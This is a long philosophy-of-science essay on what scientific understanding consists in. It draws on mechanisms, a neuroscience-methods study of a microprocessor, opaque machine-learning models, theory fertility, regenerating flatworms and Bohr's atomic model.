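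Biologists seldom derive laws in Nagel's way and instead describe mechanisms. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how researchers divide what a system does into simpler operations and then look for the part that performs each one, a step they called localisation. The heart, for example, moves blood in one direction, which requires squeezing the blood and stopping it from flowing back. Muscle does the squeezing and valves prevent the backflow.

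Carl Craver, another philosopher, proposed a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and vice versa. A heart valve passes because damaging it lets blood leak backwards, and it opens and closes more often when a person runs. The thump of the heartbeat also speeds up when she runs, but it fails the test because muffling it doesn't affect her circulation.

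We can explain a whole by its parts without treating it as their sum. William Wimsatt set out four conditions that a property of the whole must meet to be a sum. The property must stay the same if we rearrange the parts or swap them for similar ones. Adding or removing parts must change only its amount. It must stay the same however we divide the whole and put it back together, and the parts must not help or hinder each other. The mass of a heap of bricks meets all four conditions. Volume can fail, since half a litre of water and half a litre of alcohol make a little less than a litre. The pumping of the heart isn't a sum either, because turning a valve backwards would block the blood. Wimsatt thought that reductionists could still explain such properties if they described how the parts fit together.

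### Putnam's peg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought a description of the parts could imply a fact without explaining it. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) gives the dimensions of Putnam's example. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains this, because the peg's face is narrower than the square hole but its diagonal, about 1.33 inches, is too wide for the round one.

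In principle, a physicist could deduce the same result from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this deduction was at best a "terrible" explanation, because it buries the few relevant facts under a huge number of irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation is also more general, since it works for any rigid peg and board of the same dimensions.

Sober replies that explaining too much is different from failing to explain. The peg's green color would not explain why it fits the square hole, because color makes no difference to the fit. The particles do make a difference, even if they do not interest most people. Sober thinks the choice between a general explanation and a detailed one is a matter of taste.

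He is right that the details can matter. Suppose that half of smokers inhale a carcinogen that gives them a 20% risk of cancer, and the other half inhale a different one that gives them a 4% risk. The generalisation that smokers have a 12% risk is then true, but it gives the wrong risk for every individual smoker, so a doctor would want to know which carcinogen her patient had inhaled.

But Putnam's preference for the geometrical explanation is more than a matter of taste. Someone who knew the geometry could tell immediately whether a slightly larger peg would fit, while someone who had only the particle calculation would have to start again. The geometrical explanation assumes that the peg keeps its shape, though, and we need to know about particles to explain why wood does this and warm butter doesn't. Which account gives more understanding depends on which of these questions we are asking.

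Putnam also argued that the laws of economics don't follow from physics without extra facts that are accidental from the point of view of physics, such as who owns what. Lugg replies that the same is true of gases. Nobody can work out the pressure of a gas from its molecules without knowing about the container, yet most people think physicists have reduced the behaviour of gases to that of molecules.

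Jerry Fodor had a more general objection to Nagel's bridge laws. If both neurons and silicon chips can produce a mind, no single physical term will match a psychological term like "pain". The bridge law would have to contain a list, "this state of neurons or that state of silicon or…", and Fodor denied that a statement containing such a list could be a law. Sober sees no reason for this, since the law that water boils at any temperature above 100°C also covers a long list of cases. If we know every physical state that can amount to pain, and what each leads to, we can still derive what pain leads to.

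### One rhythm from many circuits

This kind of variety also seems to occur within a single species. A small group of neurons in lobsters and crabs produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of three bursts of activity that drives muscles in the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal must set these neurons' properties to get the rhythm right.

The simulated circuit had three cells, a pacemaker and two followers called LP and PY, with seven inhibitory connections between them. There were five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, and each connection could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to more or less fix the receiving cell's voltage. Trying every combination meant simulating 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

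In 4,047,375 of the circuits (20%), the three bursts came in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the timing with recordings from 99 real lobsters, and 452,516 circuits (2.2%) were within the normal range on all 15. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells. Six of the seven connections could have any strength from zero to the maximum, but the one from LP to PY almost always had to be weak. Two circuits could produce nearly identical rhythms even when many of their properties differed by a factor of three or more.

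Measuring the parts of one lobster may not be enough to understand the rhythm, because the next lobster's parts may be quite different. Averaging over many lobsters may not help either, since a circuit with average values might not work.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether searching a database of simulated circuits could settle how much real ones vary. Experiments have since provided stronger evidence of variation. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many of the important properties vary two- to sixfold in real crustaceans, which is much less than in the simulations but still a lot.

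A reductionist can reasonably reply that the parts still explain the rhythm. The pacemaker inhibits both followers, and each fires when the inhibition wears off. LP usually receives most of its inhibition through a fast connection and PY through a slow one, so LP recovers first. In some of the simulated circuits, LP had the strong slow connection and PY the stronger fast one, and PY fired first. This explanation refers only to the parts and their interactions, but doesn't depend on the exact strengths of the connections.

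The exact values matter under unusual conditions. Marder describes experiments in which crabs' circuits coped well with large changes in temperature, acidity and other conditions. When the changes became extreme, the rhythm crashed, and the crashes revealed differences between animals that had seemed alike. Someone who knew only the normal rhythm would have had no reason to expect these differences.

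### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

It is hard to tell whether an analysis of a brain has found the right parts, because nobody knows the correct answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

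Students of computer science learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. Registers store numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this the methods would recover.

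They began with the wiring diagram. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found some real groups in one region of the chip, such as transistors that store a state in time with the clock. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups revealed little about how the chip computes.

Next they disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. Disabling any of the rest, nearly 45% of the total, made no difference. The transistors that only one game needed do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that the game happened to need during start-up and the others didn't. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip contained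 "Donkey Kong transistors".

Neuroscientists often look for neurons that respond to a particular stimulus, so Jonas and Kording compared the brightness of the last pixel displayed with how often each transistor switched on. A few transistors switched on much more often at particular brightness levels, but none of the five they present directly helps set the brightness. In a sample of 64 transistors, pairs were almost uncorrelated but the group as a whole was strongly coordinated, as is also true of real neurons. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked like brain waves, but in the chip these rhythms are by-products of the computation.

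Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region improves forecasts of another region's activity. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Finally, the researchers summarised the activity of all the transistors while the chip ran Space Invaders, using six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information.

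None of this shows that reduction is the wrong way to understand a processor. The account that students learn is a reduction, with several levels between the transistor and the game. The methods failed to find those levels. Averaging over regions, for example, works best when neighbouring components belong to the same part. Simon had already noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances, so proximity is a poor guide to which components belong to the same part.

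The games were also a poor choice of behaviours. All three run on the same chip, and Donkey Kong differs from the other two because of its program, which is stored outside the chip. Studying the transistors alone could not explain the difference between the games, just as studying the molecules of a gas cannot reveal the size of its container.

The study has limits. The researchers simulated only ten seconds of each game. Nobody could play the games, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware that handles their input and output. Brains also differ from processors in many ways. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from one to the other, although they see little reason to think the methods would work better on brains.

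They suggest several ways to do better. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as addition. Methods for finding hierarchical structure, or for comparing several processors, might also help. But their most obvious suggestion is a better theory. If they had known only that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. A researcher would have to suspect that the chip does arithmetic to think of this, and she could record every transistor for years without suspecting it.

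## The case for explanation

Someone with a complete record of when each transistor in Jonas and Kording's chip switched on might not be able to explain why Donkey Kong needed a transistor that Pitfall didn't, but a student who knows about adders could. Many philosophers would say that the student understands what happened because she can explain why it happened, and that the person with only the record doesn't understand it.

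This fits the way people talk, but "grasping why" is vague. Philosophers have tried to work out exactly what a person grasps and what she can then do.

### What it takes to grasp why

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, thought that to explain something is to show how it depends on other things. Someone who has the explanation can then answer what he called "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. For example, a block slides down a ramp with acceleration

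*a* = *g*(sin *θ* − *μ* cos *θ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *θ* is the angle of the ramp and *μ* measures the friction. If the angle is 30 degrees and *μ* is 0.3, the block accelerates at 2.4 metres per second squared. Anyone who grasps the formula can work out that this would rise to 4.9 on a 45-degree ramp, or to 4.1 if we waxed the original ramp until *μ* fell to 0.1. On a ramp of less than about 17 degrees, a block that someone had pushed would slow down and stop. The block's mass makes no difference, since it doesn't appear in the formula.

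Woodward also requires the relationship to keep holding when somebody intervenes, for instance by tilting the ramp, but it need not hold under every change. The formula can explain ordinary slides even though it fails if the ramp bends or the block melts. Explanations are therefore easier to find on Woodward's account than on Hempel's, which required true general laws.

A person could memorise the formula without knowing how to use it. Henk de Regt therefore requires the theory behind an explanation to be intelligible, meaning that it has qualities that help scientists to use it. One sign of intelligibility is that scientists can see roughly what follows from the theory without calculating, which is the test that Chirimuuta borrowed. Suppose we heat a gas in a sealed steel bottle. If we think of the gas as a crowd of molecules that move faster as it gets hotter, we can see that they will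 hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise, and we need *PV* = *NkT* only to calculate by how much.

Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on who is using it. Christiaan Huygens thought Newton's idea of attraction across empty space was absurd, but later physicists used it without discomfort. Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* explains that de Regt distinguishes being able to use a theory from understanding a phenomenon, which also requires an adequate explanation of the phenomenon. Scientists can be very good at using a theory that is wrong, as Thompson points out.

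Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defines understanding why something happens as grasping a correct explanation of it. To understand a theory, a person only has to construct, or at least follow, the explanations that the theory would provide if it were true. A historian can therefore understand the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but because the theory is false, it won't help her understand fire.

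Kareem Khalifa treats understanding as a matter of degree. A person understands something better as she grasps more of the correct explanations and how they fit together, and as her grasp of them gets closer to scientific knowledge, which involves comparing them with rival explanations. A child who has heard that the moon causes the tides understands them a little. Darwin understood them much better because he also knew why the simplest version of Newton's theory got their timing wrong.

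Even knowing the correct explanation may not be enough for understanding. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a child asks why his house burned down and learns that faulty wiring caused the fire. He now knows why, but if he has no idea how faulty wiring starts fires, he hardly understands why. Alison Hills would say that he lacks certain abilities that understanding requires. Someone who understands why the house burned down can follow an explanation of the fire, explain it in her own words, and infer from the state of the wiring that a fire was likely. She can also do these things for similar cases, such as a house down the road with newer wiring.

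Stephen Grimm thinks the child lacks a demanding kind of knowledge of causes, because the child has accepted a true sentence about the wiring without seeing how the fire depended on it. Chen and colleagues, including Grimm, add that seeing how a system fits together means seeing what could happen in it as well as what does.

### Useful falsehoods

If understanding requires a correct explanation, it is odd that scientists use so many models that they know to be false. Catherine Elgin concluded that understanding doesn't require truth. Her argument about the ideal gas goes roughly like this:

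1. Physicists understand how gases behave partly through the ideal gas model.
2. The model treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, which is false of every real gas.
3. These falsehoods are central to the model, and physicists keep using them although they know better.
4. So understanding can rest on falsehoods, including central ones.

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding can include some false beliefs, but only minor ones. A historian can get a date wrong and still understand why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America, as long as her central beliefs about them are true. This allowance doesn't help much with the ideal gas model, because its assumption that molecules are points isn't minor.

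Strevens has a better answer. He thinks physicists use such idealisations to mark what makes no difference to the behaviour they want to explain. When they treat molecules as points, they mean that the size of the molecules doesn't matter, which is true, or very nearly true, of a thin gas. For air at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the ideal gas law gives the volume to within about 0.01%. At 500 times that pressure, the air takes up nearly a third more room than the law predicts. Physicists know that molecules have a size, so their understanding doesn't depend on a false belief.

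Elgin's case is stronger for whole theories that later turned out to be wrong. Copernicus thought the planets moved in combinations of circles, but most people would say he understood the solar system better than Ptolemy, who put the Earth in the middle. Someone who thinks understanding requires truth can reply that Copernicus was right that the Earth and Mars both go round the sun, which explains why Mars seems to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it. But nobody at the time could have separated the true parts of his theory from the false ones with much confidence. Truth may be part of understanding, but we can't use it as a test, because we can only check whether an explanation is true by looking for more evidence.

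### Understanding without an explanation

Peter Lipton thought people could understand things that they couldn't explain. In an essay published in 2009, after his death, he argued as follows:

1. Explanations give us certain kinds of knowledge, such as what caused an event, whether it had to happen, how it could have happened and what it has in common with other events.
2. Understanding consists of this knowledge.
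3. People can sometimes get the same knowledge in other ways.
4. So people can sometimes understand something without having an explanation of it.

One of Lipton's examples is a person who watches a mechanical model of the solar system and sees why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but can't put it into words. Another is Galileo's argument that heavy and light stones fall at the same speed. If heavy stones fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Since it can't do both, the stones must fall at the same speed. Lipton thought this argument showed that the result was necessary without explaining why it happened.

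Khalifa replies that explanation can still be the ideal by which we judge other kinds of understanding. He argues that for each of Lipton's examples, some explanation would provide more understanding. Newton's mechanics provides that explanation for the falling stones. Doubling a stone's mass doubles the gravitational pull on it, but also doubles the force needed to accelerate it by a given amount, so the two effects cancel. Khalifa can therefore accept that Galileo understood something and still say that Galileo would have understood more with Newton's explanation.

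Strevens goes further and says there is no scientific understanding without explanation. Part of his disagreement with Lipton is over what "explanation" means. If an explanation has to be something a person can communicate, the observer of the mechanical model doesn't have one. But if it can be a set of facts about what depends on what, she may have grasped one she can't state.

Khalifa's reply works less well when no explanation exists. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing explains why a uranium atom decayed at one moment rather than another. Yet a physicist who knows this, and knows the atom's chance of decaying in any given year, seems to understand the event better than someone still looking for a hidden trigger. *Beyond Explanation* by Dellsén can account for such cases because it defines understanding as grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model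 of how a phenomenon fits into a network of dependence relations. The physicist's model can include the fact that the timing depends on nothing. Dellsén's account keeps most of what makes explanation attractive, since the physicist can also use her model to work out what would happen if things were different.

### The feeling of understanding

People can be satisfied with explanations that are completely wrong. *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout, 2002) gives the example of the ancient physician Galen, who blamed melancholy on black bile and presumably found this explanation very satisfying. Trout thinks the feeling of understanding often comes from hindsight and overconfidence.

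Before President Nixon went to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. They later asked the same people to recall their estimates. Three to six months after the trip, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering their forecasts as better than they were. People who explain an event after it has happened are open to the same bias.

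In a study of overconfidence, people judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and then gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been wrong about 1% of the time but were wrong 27% of the time. Even when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were wrong 10 to 15% of the time.

Ylikoski (2009) points out in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that none of this evidence is about explanations in particular. He prefers a series of experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the participants first learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations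 of how four of them worked. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Along the way, they rated their original understanding again.

The ratings fell considerably, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, films and procedures, such as national capitals or how to cook pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. (At least one of the experiments was small. An encyclopedia entry, *Illusion of explanatory depth*, puts the number of participants at 16, all of them students at Yale.)

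Keil suggested several causes. People may think they remember how something works when they could only figure it out by looking at it. They may also confuse levels of detail. A driver who knows that the brakes stop the car may feel that she also knows how the brake lines and pads do it. And people rarely have to explain such things, so they seldom discover that they can't.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three later studies in which people who tried to explain how a zipper works then lowered their ratings of how well they understood the formation of snow. We therefore can't treat the fall in someone's rating for zippers as a measure of how badly she had misjudged her knowledge of zippers, because some of the fall may be a general loss of confidence.

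Scientists are probably not immune. Ylikoski thinks they are in a harder position than Keil's participants, because they have no correct expert explanation to compare with their own and often must rely on specialists whose work they aren't competent to judge. But this is only a problem for people who treat a feeling of insight as evidence. In *Making Sense of Understanding*, De Regt replied to Trout and defended a pragmatic account of understanding. His criterion of intelligibility depends on what scientists can do with a theory, and a feeling of insight doesn't help anyone work out what will happen to the gas in the bottle.

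### A test for explanations

If we can't trust the feeling of understanding, we need another way to test whether someone understands. Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability that comes from knowing what depends on what. People can show this ability by explaining a system, anticipating what it will do, or controlling it, which includes repairing it. Science requires explanation. A mechanic who can fix any engine but can't tell anyone how it works hasn't added much to scientific knowledge. Someone understands a system better when she can answer more questions, and more varied ones, about what would happen if things were different.

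The kind of question we ask also matters. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* reports experiments in which asking people to explain in detail how a policy would work made them less confident that they understood it, while asking them to list their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not.

This test looks a lot like prediction, at least if prediction includes the effects of interventions. Suppose someone says that friction affects the block's acceleration but mass doesn't. We can check this by predicting that the block will accelerate at the same rate with weights on it, then adding the weights and measuring. Teachers can check a student's explanation against a textbook, but researchers studying something new have to test explanations by their consequences. Heather Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* suggests that explanations are tools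 for coming up with new predictions.

But someone with an oracle could get every what-if question about the block right without understanding it herself. In a better test, she would use only what she knows, answer questions about conditions she hasn't seen, and say what her answers depend on. If she says the block's surface matters but its colour and mass don't, we can check by sanding it, painting it and loading it with weights. Someone who only forecasts how long one slide will take hasn't said what that time depends on.

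The best evidence that someone has grasped an explanation is usually the predictions they can make, especially about interventions. A supporter of the explanation view can accept this and still say that understanding consists in grasping the explanation.

### Learning from a model that nobody understands

Scientists increasingly use neural networks to study diseases, proteins and the weather. As with Alice's and Bob's models, understanding a network is different from understanding what it models. A dermatologist might learn from a network that an overlooked skin pattern is associated with cancer, and confirm this in patients, without ever finding out how the network detects the pattern. An engineer might work out exactly how the network does this without learning anything about cancer.

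The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that we can understand the world through a model without understanding much about the model's inner workings. Her main example of how models explain is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is much simpler than a neural network. Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of different races. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours are of its own type, it moves to the nearest empty square. This repeats until no more coins move, and the board ends up segregated.

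The model shows how individual preferences could segregate a neighbourhood without institutional racism, but not that this happens in real cities. Limited evidence that preferences play a part came only many years later. Sullivan calls the lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject "link uncertainty", and studying each coin's movements more closely would not have reduced it.

She then compares three neural networks whose inner workings are about equally obscure. Researchers trained one, Deep Patient, on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. When they tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, it improved predictive accuracy by 15%, but it was unexpectedly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having the test reveals little about who is ill. This suggests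 the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, and we can't tell from its predictions alone what causes the diseases.

The second network identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so Sullivan thinks they can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

The third was designed to tell from photographs on dating websites whether white Americans identified as gay or straight. Given five pictures of each person, it could pick out the gay person from a pair with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. Its creators took this to support a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But the network also used grooming and pose, which have nothing to do with these hormones, and other evidence counted against the theory. Sullivan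 concludes that the network didn't help anyone understand the causes of sexual orientation. Since all three networks were equally opaque, she attributes the differences between them to the strength of the link.

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that the link matters, but argue that understanding the network is still important. Sullivan had compared networks to a climate model that calculates factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Climate scientists don't need to know how the computer does this. But they know what a factorial is, whereas nobody can write down a simple rule for what a network does when it recognises handwritten digits. We can't list its answer for every possible image either, because there are about 10²³⁶ of them even if each image has only 28 × 28 black or white pixels.

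Sullivan thinks researchers can learn enough about a network from indirect methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect its classification. Such a map might show that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Räz and Beisbart reply that each map covers only one image, and that some popular methods fail basic checks, such as testing whether the map changes when researchers scramble the network's parameters.

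Räz and Beisbart argue mainly that a network can make good predictions for the wrong reasons. In one of their examples, a model for deciding which patients to admit to hospital learned from past records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true, but only because hospitals had given them more intensive care. A doctor who relied on the model to understand pneumonia would think that asthma protected these patients. Räz and Beisbart conclude that opaque networks can teach us about correlations, which is a weak kind of understanding, but that we need to know why their predictions succeed before we can use them to explain anything.

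The melanoma network is a good example of the problem. In 2018 some of its developers reported that their algorithm was more likely to classify a mole as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors often put a ruler next to moles that worry them. Existing knowledge about moles and cancer could not have revealed this, so somebody had to find out what the algorithm was responding to.

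In a later paper, Sullivan says that the inner details of a model matter less than the higher-level features it relies on to make decisions. This brings her fairly close to Räz and Beisbart's view. If researchers need to know whether a network relies on moles or rulers, they need to understand something about the network, though they may not have to trace its individual weights. They could start by cropping the rulers out of the photographs and seeing whether the network's answers change.

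Even before anyone has done this work, a network can help researchers decide what to investigate. Sullivan points out that doctors could test the patterns found by Deep Patient in clinical trials or by following patients over many years. Räz and Beisbart accept that networks are useful in this way, but don't think suggesting a good hypothesis is the same as explaining a disease.

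## The case for what an inquiry makes possible

Räz and Beisbart treat a good hypothesis as only a step towards understanding. On the fourth view, opening up new research and abilities is a large part of what understanding is. A theory can fit everything known and still give little understanding if nobody can do anything further with it.

Copernicus's predictions of the planets' positions were not much better than Ptolemy's, so in 1543 they gave astronomers little reason to prefer his system. But with the sun at the center, astronomers could work out each planet's distance from it relative to the Earth's. Kepler could then ask why the more distant planets move more slowly, and his answer helped Newton find the law of gravity.

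Like the others, this view has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, understanding is the ability to move on to new questions and develop new abilities, while in the weaker version, these new questions and abilities are only evidence of understanding.

### Plans, programmes and tools

In the 1920s the American philosopher John Dewey complained that philosophers treated knowing as a kind of watching. He thought an idea was more like a plan. A doctor uses a diagnosis to decide what to try and what to expect, and she finds out how good the diagnosis is by acting on it. Dewey also thought the conclusions of one inquiry mattered partly as tools for the next.

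Imre Lakatos applied a similar test to whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. Each has a core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and surrounding assumptions that they are willing to change. For example, Newton first treated the sun as a fixed point and a planet as a point orbiting it. He then let both circle their common centre of gravity, and later treated them as solid balls instead of points. As Anta (2025) explains in *Intellectual inflation*, Lakatos called a programme progressive if each new version predicted something unexpected and some of these predictions came true, and degenerating otherwise.

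Thomas Kuhn listed fruitfulness among five qualities scientists want in a theory, along with accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity. He said little about it except that fruitful theories reveal new phenomena or new relationships between known ones. But he thought it especially important in practice, because a scientist who chooses a theory is also choosing what to work on.

Ian Hacking came to believe that electrons are real because of an experiment at Stanford, where physicists were looking for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. They suspended a tiny ball of niobium, a metal, and adjusted its charge by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that if people could spray electrons at one thing to learn about another, electrons were real. Theories of the electron might keep changing, but physicists knew enough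 about electrons to use them as tools.

### Flatworms with two heads

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, wants to settle even philosophical disagreements by comparing how much new engineering each way of thinking about the world leads to. In the university's *Frequently Asked Questions* about his research, he counts discoveries and new abilities as engineering. He would judge ways of thinking by "pre-invention" as well as prediction, meaning how much they help people start new lines of research. He treats scientific concepts as metaphors, so for him, whether a group of cells really has a goal depends on whether thinking of it as having one helps biologists.

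His best-known experiments are on planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. If we cut off both ends of a worm, the middle piece normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. Like all cells, a worm's cells keep a voltage across their outer membranes, and neighbouring cells can share electric current through channels called gap junctions.

Levin's group soaked pieces of worm for a few days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. In results published in 2017, about a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. Most of the others grew into worms that looked normal, but when the researchers cut these worms up again, in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The two-headed worms also produced more two-headed worms when cut, although the researchers hadn't altered the genes of any of the worms.

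Levin thinks the cells store a plan of the finished body in their electrical state, much as a brain stores a memory, and that the drug changed the plan. This idea suggests experiments in which biologists look for the stored pattern and try to rewrite it. The genome is less helpful because, as Levin points out, biologists can't predict an animal's anatomy from its genome except by comparing it with genomes they already know. If they mix the cells of a frog embryo with those of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, they can't predict whether the resulting animal will have legs.

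Producing two-headed worms may not have required the higher-level description. The biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan saw them around 1900, when he cut planarians into very short pieces. In 2008 several groups made planarians grow heads in place of tails by blocking the gene for β-catenin, a protein that affects which of the two grows at a wound. Those groups had been studying genes and proteins, and their work led to much further research, so the molecular approach also does well on Levin's test. The octanol experiment also does not show what carries the information, because gap junctions let small molecules through as well as current. A self-sustaining chemical signal might be enough to explain why the effect lasts.

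Levin accepts that there is always a physical explanation after the fact. Someone could watch a programmer and describe every key she pressed, but the description wouldn't help anyone write another program. In the same way, he says, biologists can't work out from the chemistry of one ion channel which others to try. His group has found that many different channels and types of ion can produce the same effect, as long as the voltage is right.

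This is a good argument for thinking about voltage but a weaker one for thinking about memories and goals, because biologists can treat voltage as an ordinary large-scale quantity, like the average temperature of one of Simon's rooms. To show that talking about goals helps, Levin would need successful interventions that a biologist who thought only about voltages and proteins would have been unlikely to try. This is hard to show afterwards, because anyone can redescribe the experiment in either vocabulary. A fairer comparison would be to give two teams, one using each vocabulary, the same problem, such as regrowing a limb, and see which found new interventions faster.

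### Fertility as a sign of truth

Levin can be content with a framework that works. The philosopher Ernan McMullin thought that when a theory keeps working in this way, we have reason to believe it. He argued roughly as follows:

1. When long-lived theories run into trouble, scientists can usually correct and extend them in ways that the theories themselves suggest.
2. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the theories were completely wrong about what the world is like.
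3. So a theory with such a record is probably at least roughly true, even about things that nobody can see.

McMullin called such a record proven fertility and distinguished it from untested fertility, the promise of a theory that has no record yet.

Nolan (1999), in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, finds it odd to praise a theory because it needs more work. He thinks people value a promising theory because it might become more accurate, apply more widely or unify more phenomena. If so, a theory's promise is valuable only because of the improvements it might lead to.

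A losing lottery ticket is worthless after the draw, though, so Nolan needs a different account of why a good record should count. He imagines two theories that fit today's evidence equally well, one new and the other the third version in a series. If we trust the third version more, he thinks, it is because the general idea behind the series predates much of the evidence and has done well since.

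The gas laws fit this account. Physicists corrected the ideal gas law, which for a fixed quantity of gas is *PV* = *RT* with *R* constant, first for the room that the molecules take up (*b*) and then for the attraction between them as well (*a*):

*P*(*V* − *b*) = *RT*

(*P* + *a*/*V*²)(*V* − *b*) = *RT*

The idea that gases consist of molecules came before both corrections, and on Nolan's account it gets the credit for them.

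Segall (2009), in *The Fertility of Theories*, uses this example too, but thinks it is unusually tidy. He prefers the theory of why metal gets harder as a blacksmith hammers it. In 1934 Geoffrey Taylor proposed that metals deform when faults in the crystal, called dislocations, move through it, so a whole layer of atoms doesn't have to slide at once, just as we can shift a heavy carpet by pushing a wrinkle across it. Hammering creates more dislocations, which get in each other's way. Taylor couldn't say where the new ones came from, which led Charles Frank and Thornton Read to suggest a source in 1950. Later, electron microscopes revealed close pairs of dislocations that nobody had predicted, and these helped to explain why the hardening eventually slows down. Segall argues that such developments came from the details of the latest version of the theory and from surprises in the laboratory,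 and that nobody could have derived them from the general idea that metals deform by means of dislocations.

Schindler (2016), in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, adds that the troublesome results wouldn't have been troublesome if the general idea had predicted them. He also asks how general the idea should be. If we credit "gases consist of molecules" with every success in the series, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also credit "some things are too small to see" with them.

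These are fair criticisms of the claim that fertility is a kind of successful prediction. But a simpler version of Nolan's argument survives them. Suppose a theory on the right track has a 60% chance of coping this well with its first few surprises, and a theory on the wrong track has a 20% chance. If it copes, the odds that it is on the right track should triple, even though it predicted none of the surprises. This is close to what McMullin wanted. (Segall rejects McMullin's conclusion for another reason, which is that he doesn't think anyone can give a satisfactory account of how close a theory is to the truth.)

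Nolan's lottery ticket is more of a threat to the stronger version of the fourth view. If we want new research only because it might bring better predictions and explanations, then fruitfulness is a means to understanding and can't be what understanding consists in. Levin could reply that we also want new abilities, such as regrowing a limb, and that these are worth having in themselves. That is true, but a surgeon could learn to regrow a limb without much idea of why the method works.

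### A fruitful model of the atom

McMullin's favourite example was the model of the atom that Niels Bohr proposed in 1913. An electron circles the nucleus as a planet circles the sun, except that only certain orbits are possible. When an electron drops from orbit *m* to a smaller orbit *n*, the atom gives off light of wavelength *λ*, where

1/*λ* = *RZ*²(1/*n*² − 1/*m*²)

*Z* is the charge of the nucleus, and *R* is now a different constant, which sets the scale of the wavelengths. For hydrogen, *Z* is 1, and the formula gave the known lines correctly.

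Astronomers had also attributed some lines in a star's light to hydrogen, although the formula fit them only if *m* could be a number like 2½. Bohr suggested that the lines came from helium that had lost one of its two electrons. Helium has a *Z* of 2, so *Z*²/*m*² is 4/*m*², or 1/(*m*/2)². Orbit 5 of helium therefore gives the same value as orbit 2½ of hydrogen. Bohr predicted that one of the lines would appear even in a tube containing no hydrogen, and an experiment confirmed this in September 1913. A small error remained, but most of it disappeared when he let the nucleus move slightly in response to the electron, which made helium's *R* a little larger than hydrogen's.

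Hydrogen's lines are also double when physicists examine them closely. In 1915 and 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld explained this by adding elliptical orbits, in work that Einstein called a revelation. On a long, thin orbit, the electron moves very fast near the nucleus, and relativity slightly changes its energy. Orbits that had the same energy in Bohr's model now have slightly different energies, so a single line becomes two.

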